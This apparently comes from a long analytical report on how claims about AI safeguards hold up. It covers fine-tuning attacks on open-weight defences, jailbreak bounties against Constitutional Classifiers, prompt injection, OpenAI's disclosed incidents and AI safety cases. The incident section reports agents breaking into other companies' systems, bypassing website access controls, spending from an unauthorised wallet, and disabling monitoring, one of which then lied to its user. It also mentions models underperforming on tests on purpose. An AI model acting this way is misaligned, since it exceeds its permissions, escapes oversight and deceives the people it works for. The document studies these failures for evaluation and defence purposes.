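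The published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* says "hundreds of steps" instead of "thousands". The new wording is an improvement, and the 1,000-step attacks by Qi and colleagues don't directly refute it. But the abstract still says that adversaries "cannot" remove the safeguards, while the revised paper reports mixed results against LoRA-style attacks. "Most of the attacks we tried failed within 500 steps" would have fit the evidence better.

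In *TAMPERBENCH* (February 2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models.

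TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. This experiment measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they had lost hazardous knowledge, so it tested a different claim from the one Qi and colleagues tested. TAR's developers had reported a much smaller benefit for refusals than for hazardous knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harmfulness of one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

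### Why first evaluations mislead

Developers who choose the attacks for testing their own defence tend to choose ones it was built to stop. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumed a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly. In practice, an attacker can keep training after the developer has committed to a defence and released the weights. The researchers tested six of the defences on four models at three training speeds, using the same attack each time but letting it run for longer. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's abilities as well as its safeguards.

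Testing a defence with longer training still assumes, as the developer did, that the attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead used well-known jailbreaks, without fine-tuning, on models with these defences. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Low-effort testing also hides failures, particularly when results depend on chance. Suppose an attack works in one run out of three. A developer who runs it once has a 67% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who runs it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, reports a comparison of two defences, RepNoise and BECON. RepNoise looked better in two attack settings on the first random seed, but BECON did better in both settings on each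 of two further seeds.

Developers may also leave attacks that beat their own defence out of their main results. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, reports in an appendix that a stronger attack defeated it. The main results omit this attack because the developers wanted to show conditions under which other methods had succeeded. They deserve credit for disclosing it, but someone who read only the main results would have overestimated the defence. Nobody knows how many such failures are never reported.

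Publication bias can make re-tests overstate how often defences fail, because a team that tries and fails to break a well-known defence may have nothing to publish. Nasr and colleagues also chose their 12 defences rather than drawing them at random. Their results show that those defences can fail under strong attack, but don't establish what share of all published defences would.

### Defences that only raise the cost

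Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard can be worth having without being unbreakable, and they compare safeguards to rated safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can still be opened, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for a guard to arrive.

Some AI defences that failed against strong attacks do protect against weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues also ran an attack limited to 64 steps, with training data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every defence they tuned in this way still left a score of at least 0.82. Booster might therefore help when a company's training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not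 when someone is determined to misuse the model.

Making attackers do more work helps only if the increase is large enough to matter. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. That is more than three times as many, but 46 queries are still very few for an automated attack.

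O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, state this kind of claim well. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data so that the model would never learn it. A simple filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In a second version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material.

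"Deep Ignorance" reports that models trained on filtered data substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on biothreat-related text. This was over ten times better than defences added after training, with no detectable loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, and no defence tested in the paper withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.

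Restoring the knowledge with 1,000 steps on the same text would refute this claim. Because the budget is stated, readers can also see how modest it is. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost around $200, which might deter a casual user but wouldn't stop a funded group.

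*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge of viral proteins that filtering the training data had removed, but this took more computation in larger models. It's not clear whether the same holds for chatbots.

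Developers can also go beyond filtering training text by actively suppressing knowledge during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. To use this multiple in a decision, developers need to know the starting cost. If it applied to the $200 estimate, which concerns a different model and subject, the attack would cost about $4,000.

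### What re-tests leave open about real attackers

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for the attacks that trained a model, they supplied the part of each paper that explained the defence. They say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. Most people who want to misuse a chatbot lack both the equipment and the patience for such attacks, but others may have more time than a research team or know unpublished methods. A 95% success rate in the laboratory therefore does not estimate how often criminals succeed.

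Laboratory attackers also learn immediately whether they have succeeded, because a program or a judge scores every attempt, but someone who asks a model how to make a weapon may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The tests measure compliance or quiz scores, and neither shows that a person could carry out an attack with the model's help.

Researchers mostly tested one defence at a time in these experiments, often on small models. Companies combine several safeguards on a deployed system and can suspend an account that keeps triggering them, though the search attack often needed so few queries that it might succeed before anyone noticed. Company red teams and bounty programmes test these combined safeguards more directly. The laboratory conditions are closer to real ones for models with published weights, because an attacker can work in private for as long as they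 like, with no account to suspend.

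## Red teaming, bounties and incidents in deployed AI systems

AI companies often pay outsiders to attack the combined safeguards on a product and then publish a short statement of the result. The companies usually word these statements carefully, but people who repeat them often drop the qualifications.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models partly with classifiers, which are separate AI models that check a conversation for forbidden content and can stop a reply midway. To train the classifiers, the company writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, and has a language model generate examples of both.

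*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test in which red teamers attacked an early version of the classifiers for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. It concludes that "no red teamer found a universal jailbreak that could extract information" in similar detail to an unguarded model "across most target queries". Anthropic had invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answered in similar detail. The paper acknowledges that the red teamers did get some harmful information.

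The headline figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, because it reflects the low end of the researchers' estimate, which had a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But the total doesn't show how the effort was spread. If everyone invited had taken part, they would have averaged about 12 hours each. Later red teamers needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak in a system of the same design. Some people surely worked far longer than 12 hours, but thousands of hours can still consist largely of attempts that stop too early to find one.

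The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the goal of answering all the questions, because a jailbreak that answered only some of them would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. That is sensible for a novice, but an expert stuck on one step might need only one answer.

The system people attacked for those hours was also a prototype that refused requests much more often than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but their evidence for its robustness came from automated tests. In those tests, the newer version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. A reader who skims the paper's abstract could easily assume that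 the thousands of hours of human attacks and the small increase in refusals refer to the same system.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of its Constitutional Classifiers (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that "one universal jailbreak was found" in a bounty on the first generation. This presumably refers to the public challenge, because Sharma and colleagues had reported no universal jailbreak in their earlier test. Their finding was still true of that test, but within weeks it would have been a poor guide to the design's security.

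The paper's introduction had already loosened the claim, saying "we observed no successful universal jailbreaks in our target CBRN domain" without the condition about detail. A newsletter item on DeepLearning.AI's forum, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, then said that the system had "successfully defended against thousands of hours of human attempts" to jailbreak Claude. The item omits the partial successes, so a reader could conclude that Claude cannot be jailbroken, although the item doesn't say so.

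### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the original design with three successors. Red teamers now sought answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

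| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads replies together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

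The production version's rate is about a quarter of the original's, but it is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the two versions were equally secure, red teamers would have found about four on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of similar ones.

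Anthropic reported that after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the production version, "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". The bounty on the earlier two-stage version had also turned up none, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that version with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a poor guide to what experts could do against the two-stage version, and the same could be true of the red-teaming result for the production version.

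The result also depends on what "universal" means. Another footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions. The vulnerability in the production version worked on at least six of eight questions, so it arguably meets that definition, though not the stricter one used for the headline result.

Even a successful jailbreak may leave an attacker with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack techniques on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find techniques that degrade the answers less.

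In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new design's production classifier flagged 0.05% of queries, down from the 0.38% reported for the first generation. Anthropic could measure this low refusal rate directly because it had a complete count of the traffic. The design's resistance to attack is harder to verify because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks.

### Claude Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

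On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, and said it had been "made safe for general use". That phrase specifies no attacker or failure rate. Further down, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports more precisely that an external bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also writes that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

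The model's system card, which is published with a release and reports test results, gave more detail. According to SC Media, the bounty involved about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic's own automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most tasks in this test were simple and unlike real hacking.

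SecurityWeek wrote in its report on the launch that independent red teaming "failed to uncover critical bypasses", but the passage doesn't mention the institute's progress. Shortly after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that this wasn't a real jailbreak. As with Bitfi's "unhackable" wallet, the two sides disagreed about what counted as a break.

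On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report and says Anthropic wasn't paying her, called the behaviour "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

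If this account is right, the bypass didn't contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks. But the account comes mostly from Anthropic, including the statement that US government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The claim also has independent support from Timm and colleagues, whose July tests often broke Grok 4.5 but who found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The dispute also shows why an accurate technical claim may not settle a decision. Willison quotes an Axios report that one way to end the suspension was to make sure the models "can't be jailbroken", though Axios added that perfect resistance may be impossible. No developer could have met that condition. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't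 show how well the classifier would stop a variation on it. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and turn into an attack. A jailbreak that gives no new capability scores 0, so the Amazon technique would presumably score 0 if Anthropic is right about it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how such cases are rated, but others can at least check the ratings against the published criteria. Scores can also become outdated, since a jailbreak becomes less severe once other tools can do the same thing.

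### The UK AI Security Institute's results

Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,000 hours, while the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The results of red teaming therefore depend on who does it as well as how long they spend. Specialists who work on many companies' systems can reuse methods and tools, and most bounty participants probably have less experience.

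The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its team found universal jailbreaks "in every system we tested". This refutes any claim that those systems were unbreakable, but it doesn't establish that every future system will fail. The institute's partial progress on Fable 5 also doesn't count as a success against that model.

UKTN (2025) reports that the time the institute needs to find a universal jailbreak has grown roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That would discourage a casual user, but it is less than a day's work for a skilled person. The institute adds that the time is rising only "for certain models and categories", so a developer can't cite the 40-fold figure as evidence about its own product unless the institute tested that product against the same kind of misuse.

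### Prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack by the person using a model, whereas a prompt injection comes from someone else, and the user may have done nothing wrong.

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on about 600 scenarios, many of them new. According to figures Willison reproduced from the system card, the model resisted 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with added safeguards. The safeguards cut successful attacks by more than half, but Willison called the result "really bad" and wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

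His standard makes sense because an attacker can send many messages. If each attack had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 69%. Even at 1%, an agent that read one hostile message a day would have about a 97% chance of obeying at least one within a year. Real attacks aren't independent, since attackers reuse wordings that work and, as in the academic re-tests, adapt them to the defence.

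The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form and a database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, the NCSC explains, because it receives instructions and documents as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

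This is a hedged prediction, not a proof, and it is compatible with better success rates. Anthropic's 89% measures how often one model resisted one set of attacks, while the NCSC predicts that no improvement will bring the risk to zero. In experiments that support the NCSC's reasoning, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models confuse trusted instructions with untrusted text. They expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to tell the two apart, which would prove the pessimists wrong.

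The Record quotes the NCSC's advice to treat prompt injection as a "residual risk" and manage it through careful design, which might mean limiting what agents may do. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a confidential document, even if an email contains instructions to do so. The drawback is that people want agents that can send email.

### OpenAI's incident disclosures

Agents can also exceed their permissions without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had, on their own initiative, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page of incidents in which its agents had acted against their developers' wishes. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 incidents by mid-October.

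OpenAI added four of these that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around the site's access controls. In another, a model being tested on 26 June paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI discovered in September. In July, OpenAI could probably have said truthfully that it knew of no such purchase.

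OpenAI said it had since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such traffic. This coverage does not establish how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.

Monitoring also has to stay on. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent removed a monitoring component while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both had treated routine coding instructions as permission for these changes. OpenAI suggested the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation". It reported these incidents within about three weeks, much faster than those from June, which may mean its detection had improved.

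OpenAI's earlier statements were more modest than the claims these incidents would refute, namely that its agents never exceed their instructions or that its monitoring catches everything. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that "we make significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No incident can contradict this statement, because it promises only effort. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a service for outside developers rather than to the company's internal monitoring, warns customers that monitoring "can miss issues" and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

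Before the October incidents, OpenAI also warned that its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026). In the hospital and wallet cases, earlier models had written down their doubts about whether they were allowed to proceed. Investigators may get fewer such clues from Astra, so finding fewer incidents wouldn't necessarily mean there was less misbehaviour.

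### Missing incidents and missing denominators

The public record depends heavily on what companies decide to publish. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the public learned of it from outside researchers and Reuters. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", but outsiders need to know about similar cases to estimate how often such incidents happen. First accounts can also be incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later added to theirs.

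OpenAI still deserves some credit for its disclosures. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear less safe than one that does neither, so published incident counts are a poor basis for comparing companies' safety.

The disclosures also don't give the number of tasks the agents performed. Nineteen incidents would be about one in 53,000 if the agents performed a million tasks, and one in 53 million if they performed a billion. A wider catalogue from the evaluation group METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), lists 44 cases, 25 of which (57%) involved both overreach and deception. The true share of overreaching agents that deceive people could be higher, because an agent that hides its actions well won't appear in the catalogue, or lower, because investigators may be more likely to write up a case that involves deception.

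Bounties at least record the number of attempts, but the system under test keeps changing. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the original classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, two of the successors guarded Opus 4, and the production version guarded Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. That is plausible, but using different models still makes the comparison less clean. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a different classifier from the one that bounty hunters had attacked for 1,000 hours. The new classifier blocks more, so the old result probably carries over, but only a new test can confirm that.

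## AI safety cases and the reviews of them

Bounties, incident reports and laboratory tests each provide narrow evidence about an AI system, and whoever decides whether to release it has to combine that evidence. A safety case combines this evidence in a written argument, so that other people can look for weak points.

### From a top claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim and its context: the version of the system, its users, the tools it can reach and the oversight it is under. The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine one of these steps.

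*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example based on a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The template is for an inability case, an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm, here by helping with cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer relies on noticing a new kind and shutting the model down quickly. The details in the table are invented.

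| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk |
| Sub-claim | The developer will detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within 7 days |
| Narrower claims | Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day; the developer revises its safety case within 5 days; it takes the system offline within 1 more day |
| Side-claim | The steps follow one another without delay |
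| Evidence for the last step | The developer has successfully tested its emergency shutdown procedure |
| Defeater | Signs that the company would not follow the procedure under pressure |

The side-claim that no time passes between the steps is easy to leave out, but one, five and one days add up to seven only if it is true. Writing it down lets a reviewer check, for example, whether anyone works on the revision at weekends.

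Defeaters can challenge a case at different points. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as a month-long attack that nobody noticed would contradict the claim about monitoring. An undermining defeater, such as incomplete records of the shutdown test, casts doubt on the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, a planned drill might go perfectly and still be little evidence of whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

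Barrett and colleagues used the Assurance 2.0 method, which treats a claim as unsupported if it has an unresolved defeater (a reason to doubt it), and does the same for all claims that depend on it. The claim counts as false only if someone establishes a defeater that directly contradicts it. Reviewers of AI safety cases have mostly found unsupported claims, and readers can easily mistake those findings for proof that a system is dangerous.

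### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries where failures can kill people, including aviation, car-making and healthcare, later adopted them. The method's best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft.

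On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have uncovered the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The flying record was evidence of safety, but part of it came from aircraft without the mid-air refuelling system, which was added later.

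The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the method itself encourages this mistake. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Practitioners mostly accept that the bias exists but say a good process can correct for it. Haddon-Cave, who complained of a culture of "paper safety", wanted to keep the method but shorten the documents and rename them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the opposite. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the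 discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

This is a good reply when the opponent actually scrutinizes the safety case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that the company had supported the safety case without reading the reports. A courtroom also has a judge, whereas an AI company that writes a safety case for its own model usually decides for itself whether the arguments are good enough to release it.

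### What AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

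They also criticise the cyber template on which Barrett and colleagues based their example. One of its claims is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", and the template cites evidence for this without arguing how the evidence supports the claim. As Leveson might expect, a case built this way can end up confirming what the developer already believes.

The criticism is fair, but it is harder to act on for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Developers can take some measures during development, such as filtering training data, which O'Brien and colleagues tested. A developer could explain such choices in its safety case alongside the test results. However, the example that Feakins and colleagues offer as an improvement has the top claim "Frontier AI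 System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is absolute and gives no time period or probability.

### How to put a probability on a safety case

A safety case's top claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can be certain that the claim is true, so decision-makers also need to know how much confidence it deserves. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a weather forecast of "sunny", and the confidence in it to how often the forecaster is right, such as 19 times out of 20.

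A developer can make a weaker safety claim in exchange for more confidence in it. For example, it is hard to support a claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but a claim that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage may deserve much more confidence. The weaker claim is often more useful, because a decision-maker can compare the stated risk with the benefits of release.

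To calculate confidence in the seven-day shutdown, Barrett and colleagues assumed for illustration that the evidence makes it 60% likely that monitoring works within a day, 90% likely that the revision takes no more than five days, and 80% likely that the shutdown takes no more than one. If the three are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the probability that all of them hold is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%

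A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which gives a lower bound even if the three are related:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 30%

Barrett and colleagues also allowed for doubt about four side-claims, and the two results fell to 20% and zero. For 95% confidence in this small fragment, with equal confidence in each of its seven parts, each part would need

0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 99.3%

A case with 70 such parts would need about 99.93% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify even 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down their main product within a day.

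Multiplying probabilities also penalises careful work, because every claim a developer adds lowers the overall score. A careless case with three claims can score higher than a thorough one with thirty. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow manual corrections for this. They say the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to find the parts that most need work.

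Someone must also supply the individual probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template holds. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the statement that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down.

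The panel gave similar answers in ten runs, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, and seven nearly equal estimates for very different problems could mean that the panel was mostly answering "fairly likely". The forecasting test can't show whether the estimates are accurate either, because its questions had answers that anyone could look up, while a general statement about developers' incentives may never get a clear answer.

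Many practitioners distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some proposed methods can give implausible results and that supporters of these methods mostly illustrate them with examples rather than test them.

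### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation, such as how people were monitoring it. It then used test results to argue that the model lacked these abilities.

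Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its defeaters unusually clearly. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

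The reviewers' strongest objection was to the premise that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

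Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly passes the reviewers' threshold, since Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. Both failures were accidents, so neither shows that a scheming model could cause such a failure on purpose. But the CrowdStrike failure alone refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because nobody at CrowdStrike had to hide anything for the harm to occur.

The reviewers judged the test results moderate evidence that the model does badly on the specific tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak evidence that it lacks those abilities in real use, which is what DeepMind needed to show. A model might underperform in tests on purpose, or do better once it has tools and a longer memory. DeepMind listed several defeaters (reasons its argument could fail) and said the case would hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was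 acceptable.

The reviewers found that one premise of the safety case was false as written and that several others lacked evidence, but they did not disprove its conclusion by showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or published it only as research.

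### A target of 1 in 10,000

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others later tried to reuse DeepMind's case when drafting a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work beside people. DeepMind's argument didn't transfer well because it depends on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy the model.

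The draft's top claim, which is much more specific than DeepMind's, is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the robots that use the agent's code. The researchers divided the 1 in 10,000 allowance among the possible causes.

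| Cause of harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The draft's own list of defeaters includes an open one against the top claim: "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment". The draft doesn't explain why the limit is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and nobody has estimated how likely the claim is to be true. Most of the evidence is marked "to be gathered", and the hypothetical decision is whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent.

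Testing alone could not establish the figure, because by the rule of three it would require a clean record over about 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years for a single company. The figure would therefore have to depend on an argument that might itself be flawed.

Still, putting a number on the risk lets readers catch errors they would miss if the draft had called every risk "very low". The draft divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, but it gives the code alone a limit of 1 in 40,000. That is the entire allowance for scheming, so nothing is left for the other systems. The researchers note that they haven't yet set the allocations at this level.

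### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed safety arguments for models in use. Its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) covered sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine ways a model might cause catastrophic harm.

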